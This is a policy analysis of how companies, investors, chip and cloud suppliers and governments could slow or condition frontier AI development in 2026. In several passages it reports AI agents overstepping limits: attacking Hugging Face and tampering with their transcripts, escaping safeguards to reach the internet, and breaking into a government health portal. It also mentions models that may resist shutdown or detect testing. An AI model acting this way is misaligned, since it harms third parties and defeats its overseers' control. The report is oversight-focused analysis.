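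OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the Hugging Face attack, and moved to contain them. On 7 August it said it could not rule out a "Critical" rating for Astra's cyber abilities, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, August 2026). It also stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on models meant for deployment. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company restarted its largest planned run on 28 August and formally rated Astra "Critical" on 1 September. Customers began to get the model two days later.

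This was the first real test of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold. The prospect of crossing it contributed to a pause, which is more than sceptics of voluntary frameworks might have expected. However, the release began less than four weeks after the first warning, and OpenAI decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough. It limited access to Astra's full cyber capabilities, which it had been worried about, to a small group of testers.

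The September pause was broader. Business Standard reports that it followed an incident in which an internal model bypassed its safeguards to reach the internet, and that OpenAI says the pause hurt its competitive position. Days later the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). Giving up a finished product is expensive, and this decision is the strongest evidence of restraint in OpenAI's record. It limits what customers can do with the model but does not by itself stop OpenAI from using the model for research.

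Anthropic had already made a similar trade. It held its Mythos model back from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that this probably gave up much of a several-month lead, as techtrenches.dev recounts. AI's share of Anthropic's research jumped to 26% over nearly the same period, so keeping a model from customers evidently did not prevent the company from automating its own work. Anthropic also kept releasing products in the autumn. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its stock market listing.

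### Whether firms can restrain themselves

There is good evidence that companies will restrain themselves when the delay lasts only weeks and they have a specific problem to fix. November's delay is the most encouraging case, because Anthropic says no incident forced it. It also came eleven days after the listing, when a new public company might have worried about disappointing its shareholders.

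Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes the rise alongside mounting criticism of the company from the AI safety community. MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy, so the rise doesn't show that investors reward caution. But it does make it harder for a chief executive to argue that shareholders will punish any delay.

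Amodei writes that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He argues that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. No company has yet slowed down that much. The six-week delay may well be worth having, but it gives a company that believes this argument only about a ninth of the shorter period it says would help.

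The 14-day wait causes an even smaller delay. It applies to research that would make future models more capable, while safety and security work is exempt, and Anthropic decides which is which. During the wait, staff can still do capabilities research with the previous model. Suppose the new model would make that research 20% faster. Work that takes 14 days with the old model would take about 11.7 days with the new one, so the wait delays progress by about 2.3 days. The delay is longer when a model is a bigger step towards recursive self-improvement, which is a good feature of the rule, but even for a model that would double the speed of research, it is only seven days. According to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026), Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. With the 20% speed-up, that would delay progress by 10 to 15 days.

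No company in the 2026 cases gave up frontier development or let an outsider decide when it could resume. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find this out. This is a good objection, because a company under competitive pressure will nearly always have some evidence that its safety work is going well, and the people weighing that evidence will have spent years building what they might have to give up. Amodei also writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

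The January decision has the same weakness on a smaller scale. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei's condition for a further delay: "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". An analyst could help by proposing what "satisfied" should mean before the results come in. For example, the company could agree to wait another six weeks if a hired team of hackers copies the weights from the new clusters, or if its monitoring misses more than a set share of sabotage planted to test it. Executives could still ignore the result, but they would have to explain why to a board and staff who knew what the company had agreed to.

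## What investors, funders and suppliers of chips and computing can decide

A developer relies on others for the money, data centres, chips and electricity it needs to start a training run, and only a handful of companies provide some of these. Its investors and suppliers could slow a project without waiting for a new law, but most of them earn more when the project goes faster.

### What a training run needs from outside

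| Input | Main suppliers | Roughly how soon a refusal would slow a run |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Shareholders, private funds, lenders, the suppliers themselves | Years, for a developer with plenty of cash |
| Cloud capacity | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceXAI and smaller firms such as Lambda | Days to months |
| AI chips | Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Google with Broadcom | Months |
| Memory chips | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | Months |
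| Chip manufacturing | TSMC, for nearly all the most advanced AI chips | Months to years |
| Chip-making machines | ASML, for the most advanced type | Years |
| Power and sites | Local utilities, grid operators and landlords | Years for a new site |

The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* lists four families of chip that Anthropic uses, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so no single chip designer could halt its work. But the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the main processors for all four, and TSMC relies on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Either company could therefore disrupt the supply of all four families by refusing to sell. The effect would be slow, because chips already in data centres would keep working. It would also be indiscriminate, because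 neither company can tell whether a new chip will train a dangerous model or run a hospital's software.

Power is also a bottleneck, but a US utility generally has to serve customers on equal terms, so it can't turn away a data centre because it fears superintelligence. It can only be slow to connect one. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguishes capacity that a developer has under contract from capacity with power and permits. TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google* reports, for example, that Lambda failed to secure a lease on a building in time, which gave both sides the right to cancel its $34.9 billion contract with Anthropic. Neither had cancelled by 10 November.

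Anthropic's stock market filings give the best public figures on what a developer owes its suppliers. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing. The table combines the terms in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* with TNOnline's updates. The SpaceXAI figure comes from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, and the information on share purchases comes from Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

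| Supplier | What Anthropic has agreed to spend | The supplier's stake in Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion in equipment leases | Bought shares privately alongside the listing |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | About $23 billion invested before the listing, and more shares bought alongside it |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Not among the private buyers |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | About $18 billion invested |
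| Microsoft | At least $47.2 billion | Bought shares privately alongside the listing |

These five account for about $560 billion, or roughly 63% of the total if that total counts every deal in full. Nvidia, AMD, Micron and TSMC also bought shares in the $26 billion private sale, so an analyst who writes separately for investors and suppliers will often be writing for the same companies.

### The levers and their legal form

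| Sponsor | Lever | Legal form | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investor | Withhold money or attach conditions | Investment agreement, board seat | The developer can find another investor |
| Public shareholder | Vote, sell or sue | Company and securities law | Founders may control the vote |
| Lender | Refuse a loan or set conditions | Loan covenants | Useless if the developer needn't borrow |
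| Cloud company | Decline or suspend capacity | Capacity contract, terms of use | Breach of contract, or a rival steps in |
| Chip supplier | Choose who gets chips first | Supply contract | Little control after delivery |
| Grant-maker | Require a safety review | Grant conditions | Frontier training doesn't depend on grants |
| Government customer | Require safeguards | Purchasing contract | The developer can decline the sale |
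| Insurer | Refuse cover or charge more for it | Policy terms | The developer can go uninsured |

### Investors and shareholders

Anthropic designed its shares so that investors could not take control. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), one special share gives a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Any four of the seven can decide how to cast those votes, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. An investor who bought every share on the public market would still lose any general vote that the founders opposed. Strategic business partners mainly hold shares with no votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints most of the directors.

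Public shareholders have somewhat more power in court. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Delaware law lets shareholders of a listed company sue to enforce that balance if together they own at least $2 million of its stock, or 2% of the company if that is less. At the first day's closing price of $97.17, about 20,600 shares would be enough, which a foundation or a wealthy individual could afford. Winning would be much harder, because courts defer to directors who are informed, free of conflicts of interest and not wholly unreasonable. The same deference helps directors if shareholders sue them over profits lost by delaying a model for safety reasons.

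Private investors can ask for more because they negotiate before they pay. Google has promised Anthropic a further $20 billion that depends on performance targets, and Amazon has promised up to $15 billion subject to conditions. Conditional funding is evidently normal at this scale, so an investor could in principle also require a security audit before releasing money. The published accounts of these deals describe targets, spending minimums and ownership caps, but the full contracts could also contain safety terms.

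Threatening to withhold money would put little pressure on Anthropic at the moment. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company had about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. It raised over $100 billion more in November. Its computing bill for the first half of the year was about $8.9 billion, and at that rate the June funds alone would cover its computing bills for more than seven years. But Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives. Amodei has said that Anthropic hopes to borrow in future, and lenders could then set conditions.

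OpenAI is a better target for investors this winter. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* reports that SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX are among the investors in talks over a funding round of around $30 billion. If the round is still open, these investors can propose terms that a buyer of listed shares can't.

### When a sponsor has used its power

In the best-known example of a funder buying influence for safety reasons, the foundation Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years in 2017, and the foundation's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The foundation said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, which would let it influence OpenAI's approach to safety. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion, more than 30 times the grant, and after that OpenAI had little need of the foundation's money. Karnofsky kept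 his seat until 2021. A board seat could give a safety-minded director information and a vote, but the grant did not give the foundation a veto over training.

In November 2023, investors pushed much harder in the opposite direction. Heavy investor pressure and a staff revolt brought Sam Altman back to OpenAI within days of his dismissal, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The board had complained about Altman's candour, so the dispute was not simply about safety versus profit. But it shows how quickly investors can act when they believe their investment is at stake.

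These two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and a quiet refusal to invest would leave no public record. But they fit the obvious explanation that the foundation had no financial stake in how fast OpenAI moved, while the investors had a large one.

### What the stock market filings disclose

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft prospectus on 1 June, published it on 26 October and began trading on 19 November. OpenAI has also filed confidentially but has not listed. Altman said in September that it was an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*), and OpenAI's president now expects the company to be ready in 2027. Outsiders can't compare the two companies' warnings until OpenAI publishes its prospectus. US rules require it to publish at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares to investors, so an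 analyst who wants to influence those investors should do most of the work before the prospectus is published.

Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its document for investors to risks, while SpaceX devoted 38 of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that models might resist shutdown, and that flaws could pass from one generation of models to the next through recursive self-improvement. In an earlier draft, it acknowledged that models may detect when someone is testing them, which makes the tests less reliable. That draft gave no figure for safety spending, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, though Anthropic had separately said that safety work used about 6% of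 its AI research computing in a sample week in July.

The most useful disclosure for a risk analyst came on 2 November, when Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. METR's estimate suggested that Anthropic was approaching this threshold. The statement deserves more weight than a blog post because a company has legal reasons not to mislead investors. But it is still a forecast, and lawyers have reasons to include every risk they can think of, since a company that has warned investors is harder to sue.

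Now that Anthropic is listed, it must also publish quarterly and annual reports. It generally has four business days to disclose a cyberattack after judging it important to investors. The theft of a frontier model's weights would probably qualify, but an internal model exceeding its permissions might not, because securities law protects investors from losing money and covers other harm only when that harm affects the company's value.

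Share prices are also a poor guide to the risk of extinction. If an investor thinks there is a 5% chance that AI kills everyone, that lowers the expected value of Anthropic's shares by 5%, but it does the same to supermarket shares and government bonds, so selling Anthropic would not make the investor safer. thezvi makes the same point about Anthropic's stock and its debt. Prices can reflect the risk of smaller disasters, such as an escaped agent that causes lawsuits and new regulation, and investors have a financial reason to ask about those.

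### Cloud and chip suppliers

A cloud company can act much faster than a shareholder. In January 2021 Amazon suspended the social network Parler about a day after notifying it, saying that Parler had failed to remove violent posts. A federal judge declined to order Amazon to restore service. Anthropic has probably negotiated stronger protection in a $110 billion contract than Parler had, and it spreads its work across several suppliers. If one of them cut it off, moving that work would be costly and slow, as Anthropic has warned investors, but the company would not have to stop operating.

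The suppliers also have a conflict of interest. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceXAI all sell computing capacity to Anthropic and compete with it in AI. If Google withheld chips on safety grounds while still training its own Gemini models, Anthropic could reasonably suspect that Google wanted to weaken a rival. An agreement among several cloud companies to refuse a customer would put more pressure on that customer, but it could break competition law. Their ties to Anthropic have already attracted antitrust scrutiny. A joint refusal would probably need government approval, or at least a neutral body to decide when it applied.

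Cloud companies might do more good by confirming what a developer is doing. Critics objected that nobody outside Anthropic would see its delayed training run begin. Its suppliers could help, because they can see how much of their capacity it is using. They would need Anthropic's permission to tell anyone, and usage alone may not show whether Anthropic is training a model or serving customers. A cloud company could also find it harder to observe equipment that Anthropic leases. Even so, a contract term that let an outside evaluator check usage records during an announced pause would place almost no burden on the supplier.

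Chip suppliers have more influence when chips are scarce, and Anthropic says that TSMC has at times been unable to meet demand. A supplier could then give priority to customers who pass a security review. Its influence would shrink as supply caught up, and companies could keep using the chips they already owned. Governments can strengthen this influence with export controls.

Anthropic has to pay for much of its computing capacity whether or not it uses it, which might discourage a pause. SpaceXAI alone will charge about $3.1 billion a month once all its machines are running, or about $4.3 billion over six weeks. But Anthropic doesn't lose that money when it delays a training run. It shares capacity across all its work and has more demand than it can serve, so it can use the spare machines to serve Claude customers. If demand weakens, a delay will become more expensive.

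### Government customers and insurers

A large customer can press a developer to strengthen its safeguards or to weaken them. A government could, for example, refuse to buy AI from any developer that lacked certain safeguards. But in the most prominent recent US case, in early 2026, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift its limits on using its AI for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

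Insurers have a reason to demand safeguards, because they lose money when things go wrong and gain nothing from a faster model. But they can only demand safeguards from developers they are willing to cover, and Anthropic told investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. US law requires the operator of a large nuclear reactor to carry $500 million of private insurance, so it cannot run the reactor if insurers refuse. Frontier developers face no equivalent rule. Such a rule would be more useful against accidents like the Hugging Face break-in than against human extinction, which no policy would be large enough to compensate for.

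### How US health agencies review risky biology before paying for it

The closest working precedent for a safety review by a sponsor comes from biology. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding certain experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more infectious or more deadly. Such work is a form of gain-of-function research. It might help scientists prepare for a pandemic, but an accident might also start one. The government lifted the pause in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a review called P3CO, short for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight". It worked as follows:

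1. A scientist applied for a grant, usually to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and other scientists judged the proposal's merit.
2. If NIH was considering funding it, its staff asked whether the work could reasonably be expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic.
3. If so, they sent it to a departmental panel with expertise in fields such as security, ethics, law and public health.
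4. The panel applied eight criteria. Among other things, it asked whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method could answer the same question and whether the laboratory could do the work safely.
5. The panel could recommend funding, funding with extra precautions or no funding, and NIH made the decision.

Unlike in most AI safety frameworks, people outside the research team examined the danger before the work began, and the team could not get the money until they had given their assessment. The review's weak point was step 2, where NIH staff chose which projects to send to the panel. They sent only a handful, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in January 2023 that the department had not set a clear standard for what could be "reasonably anticipated".

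In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy. It required scientists and their institutions to screen proposals first, covered more pathogens and kept a departmental review for the most dangerous work. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered a replacement within 120 days and paused federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. Under his order, violators can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. The deadline passed on 2 September 2025 without a new policy. Anyone proposing the review as a model for AI should check which version is in force and say which one they mean.

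The review doesn't cover privately financed research, because a funding condition applies only to people who want the money. Trump recognised this gap and, in the same order, asked officials for a strategy on research without federal funding and for proposals for new laws where their powers fell short. Nearly all the AI research that matters is privately financed, so a similar condition would not cover it. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by June, mostly from companies and investment funds, and losing a research grant would barely affect it.

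An earlier US policy, from 2014, applied more broadly. A university that accepted federal money for life-science research had to review its experiments of concern with 15 listed agents and toxins, even when someone else paid for the experiments. A similar policy for AI could require review of every large training run at any company that sells to the government. Developers could avoid it by giving up government customers, so it would work only if those contracts were worth more to them than the time lost to review.

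The reviewers' incentives are also harder to copy. An NIH official who refuses a risky grant can spend the money on something else, and NIH doesn't lose a market if a foreign laboratory finishes first. An investor that refuses to fund a risky training run may lose both the returns and its place in the next funding round.

### Are sponsors the right audience?

The argument for writing to sponsors is that a handful of executives at Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia could impose a condition on several developers at once, whereas Anthropic's leadership can bind only Anthropic. Some of these executives have already made encouraging statements. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called for "deliberate pacing" in September, according to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*.

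Investors have a financial reason to oppose delay. Amazon's stake of roughly 9% in Anthropic was worth about $160 billion on the first day of trading, counting all the shares that Anthropic might have to issue. If a delay cut Anthropic's value by 1%, Amazon would lose about $1.6 billion on paper, as well as any cloud business that went elsewhere. Most of the benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe would go to the rest of the world. thezvi reads the prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core business plan, without which Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals. On that reading, an investor who asked Anthropic to avoid recursive self-improvement would be asking it to abandon the plan the investor had put money into.

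The objection is strong against asking Amazon or Google for a long delay, but it applies less to some other sponsors. A lender gets the same interest whether Anthropic comes first or second, and loses money if a disaster ruins the company. An index fund that owns shares in rival developers gains little if one of them beats another, and it owns shares in the other businesses that a catastrophe would damage. These sponsors have better reasons to be cautious, though they currently have less power at Anthropic than Amazon or Google.

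It also matters how much the analyst asks for. A sponsor that would never give up six months of progress might accept an outside security test costing a few million dollars, especially if a stolen model would reduce the value of its investment. For the OpenAI funding round, a usable decision statement would be:

> Before signing, SoftBank's investment committee decides whether to invest on the current terms, invest on condition that an outside team tests the security of OpenAI's model weights every six months, or wait.

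OpenAI could reject the condition and raise the money elsewhere. It is less likely to do so if the test costs little and several large investors ask for it. The analyst should therefore estimate what the condition would cost OpenAI, how hard SoftBank would be to replace, and how much a failed test would change.

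## What governments can decide

A government can impose a condition on every company in its territory if a law gives an official that power, whereas an investor can only ask a developer to accept one. Existing laws mostly cover what companies must disclose and what they may sell. None of the governments below requires a general license for frontier training, so a developer can usually start a training run without asking for permission.

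### Seven powers and who has them

| Power | Where it is in force | Legal text | Maximum penalty | Has anyone used it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require information | California, and New York from 1 January 2027 | SB 53, RAISE Act | $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeats in New York | Companies file and publish reports in California |
| Set conditions on release | EU, China | AI Act (Article 55), China's generative AI measures of 2023 | EU: 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. China: suspension of the service, and fines under other laws | China has registered hundreds of services. EU enforcement began in August 2026 |
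| Block or withdraw a release | EU, China | AI Act (Article 93), the same Chinese measures | As above | China has pulled major apps. The EU power is new |
| Punish | US | Federal Trade Commission Act, computer-crime laws | Deletion of a model, fines for breaking an order, prison | Yes, though not over a frontier training run |
| Control chips | US, Netherlands | In the US, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | In the US, 20 years in prison and $1 million per criminal violation | Yes, repeatedly since 2022 |
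| Fund safety work | UK, US and others | Ordinary budgets | None | Yes, on a small scale |
| Act in an emergency | US, UK, China | Defense Production Act, Civil Contingencies Act 2004, Emergency Response Law | $10,000 or a year in prison in the US, three months in the UK | The US used its Act to demand AI companies' reports in 2023 |

### Requiring information

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and it puts its heaviest duties on developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Those companies must:

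- publish a safety framework and follow it
- publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it
- send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury

The summaries of internal use matter most for recursive self-improvement. The law also protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers.

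Under SB 53, a stolen model or a loss of control counts as an incident only if it leads to death or injury. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) recounts that an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June. OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. If nobody was physically harmed, SB 53 probably did not require a report. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents that tampered with their transcripts during the Hugging Face attack might qualify.

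Only California's attorney general can sue for the fines under SB 53. The fines are probably a smaller threat than embarrassment or a court record that investors can use. Anthropic, for example, will spend $1 million about every 14 minutes on its contract with SpaceXAI once all the machines in the contract are running. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI said it had complied. Because SB 53 requires companies to follow their frameworks, that kind of complaint is now an accusation of breaking the law rather than just of hypocrisy.

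New York's RAISE Act has similar thresholds but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Before the law took effect, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and cut the maximum fine to $3 million.

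Both laws face a federal threat. In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to set up a group to challenge state AI laws in court. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that a new Justice Department task force, announced on 5 November, is taking over the work of an AI task force that the attorney general announced in January. Congress could also replace the state laws with a federal one. OpenAI has proposed a federal law that would adopt recent and pending state rules, an approach that Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes as "reverse federalism". That would protect the rules from a court challenge based on conflict with federal policy, but it might stop California from going further.

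### Setting conditions and blocking a release

The European Commission has the strongest explicit powers over a finished model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Its developer must test it, reduce its serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For models already on the European market in August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

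Enforcement can go through four steps:

1. The Commission requests documents and information from the developer.
2. If the answers are inadequate, or if independent scientists have warned of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code if necessary.
3. It can then require the developer to comply, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can fine a developer that breaks the rules, gives false information or refuses access.

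For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the largest fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission does not have to publish its requests for information, so outsiders may not hear of the first ones. An analyst writing for the Commission can still suggest questions to ask, such as how much of a developer's research is now done by AI.

These powers mostly concern models on the European market. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches that market. A developer must still notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the threshold, and it can know this before training finishes. So the Commission may get advance warning of a dangerous training run, but it has no clear power to stop one. A company that never sold the model in Europe could probably use it for research in California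 without breaking the Act.

China's controls also apply mainly at release. Under the 2023 measures, a company that offers the public a generative AI service able to influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. By March 2025 the internet regulator had registered 346 services. The measures exempt systems that a company develops but does not offer to the Chinese public. Much of the assessment concerns political content, so a model could pass and still pose the kind of danger this report covers.

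Chinese companies take these rules seriously. The South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (July 2026) that ByteDance and Alibaba were preparing to switch off products before rules on humanlike AI took effect on 15 July. The regulator can also move fast. In July 2021 it ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing service Didi four days after the company listed in New York, and a year later it fined Didi about $1.2 billion over its handling of data.

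The UK has no comparable law for frontier models. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 lists no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive bill and a single regulator. The UK government's testing institute is well regarded, but developers cooperate with it voluntarily.

### Punishing a developer

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers from unfair or deceptive business practices. Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (September 2026) that an official had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry. The FTC can demand documents and go to court if a company refuses. It usually can't fine a company for a first offence, but it can ask a judge for an injunction. It has also made companies destroy models. In 2021, for example, it required Everalbum,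 a photo app, to delete facial recognition algorithms built with photos that users had not agreed to share for that purpose.

The Federal Trade Commission perhaps has the best existing legal argument of any federal agency for stopping a training run. Under the law it enforces, a practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. A dangerous training run might meet that definition. But no court has accepted this argument, and a judge would want evidence about the specific run, because general estimates of the risk of catastrophe would not be enough.

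Criminal law is limited in a different way, because the main federal hacking statute requires intent. A developer whose agent breaks into a website without being told to may not have intended the break-in. Jay Clayton, who leads Trump's AI task force, takes a stricter view. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said, according to the government technology publication MeriTalk (2026). That may be a good principle for a new law, but prosecutors have to use the existing statute. According to Görgen, a private group has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under California's anti-hacking law, and that lawsuit may test the question of responsibility sooner.

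### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevents them from hacking other systems.
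2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

CNA reports that at a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to announce by the end of the month how they will introduce the controls. They will also "aim to" have the board committees meet by 31 January to review compliance.

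The Accord is a statement of intent and creates no legal duties (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It has no penalty, and no public authority receives the auditors' reports. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, mentioned "consequences" for companies that break it but did not say what they would be. The Accord also sets no common standard, so an auditor could truthfully certify that a weak set of controls was "operating as intended".

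The Accord can be enforced in one indirect way. If a company falsely told customers that it had met the Accord, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive, and shareholders could sue over a false statement that affected the stock. Both remedies depend on a specific claim, so a vague one is legally safer. The Accord itself states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) in The Western Journal, a partisan outlet that quotes the text at length.

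The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order Trump signed the same day, directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their documents. The order uses the existing legal definition of AI, so "super intelligence" can refer to an ordinary chatbot in a US government document. An analysis of ASI for a federal reader therefore needs to define the term on its first page.

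### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump created the task force, which he calls the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Hindustan Times names three vice chairs: FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael of the Defense Department and Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office. The members include Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as a member. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside government.

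The Force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, as the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports. Its charter calls for a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the harm that excessive regulation could do. It had adopted the charter by 15 October, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). If the 120 days run from then, the report is due around 12 February 2027 instead of 1 February.

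The Force can only make recommendations, but several of its members run agencies with legal powers. Ferguson's agency can investigate, Hegseth's can set terms for military contracts, and Bessent's can impose financial sanctions. An analyst could therefore address some recommendations to a member's agency, which could act without waiting for Congress.

Incident reporting is the clearest opening for a risk analysis. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the Force has told AI companies to report incidents, and Clayton has said that the Force is considering a mandatory system. Clayton cited 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents submitted through the State Department's website during tests. He wants companies to keep developing their models while they report, so he looks like a good reader for an analysis of reporting rules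 but not for an analysis of a pause.

The Force may also let the industry regulate itself. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton could permit companies to set up their own body for safety and security standards. Clayton used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises such a body for stockbrokers. That body can fine brokers or expel them from the business because federal law makes membership compulsory for most of them. Without such a law, an AI body could do no more than end a company's membership, and the company could keep operating.

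Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objects that the Force has no durable strategy backed by Congress. She is right that Trump or a later president could dissolve it with a signature.

### What Congress can do under a likely veto

Democrats will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats in the new Congress, including two senators from outside the party who vote with it, according to the Associated Press count in Hanson (2026), *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*. CBS News' *Peltola wins Alaska 2026 Senate election* (2026) gives the same total, one more than WilmerHale counted. In the House, WilmerHale's figure of 256 is consistent with NBC's projection of at least 255, made as votes came in and reported in NDTV Profit's *US Midterm Election Results 2026* (2026).

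If every Democrat votes for an AI bill, it needs four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and 34 Republican representatives. Trump told an interviewer "I'll become Mr. Veto" but added that he would probably make deals at some point, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026).

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and favours slowing AI down, thinks supporters could win over four Republicans but could not override a veto. He expects very large majorities for some narrower measures, including rules against the theft of model weights and tighter chip controls. He also points to must-pass bills, such as the annual defence bill and the 12 bills that fund the government. A president who vetoes one of these also blocks money for something he wants.

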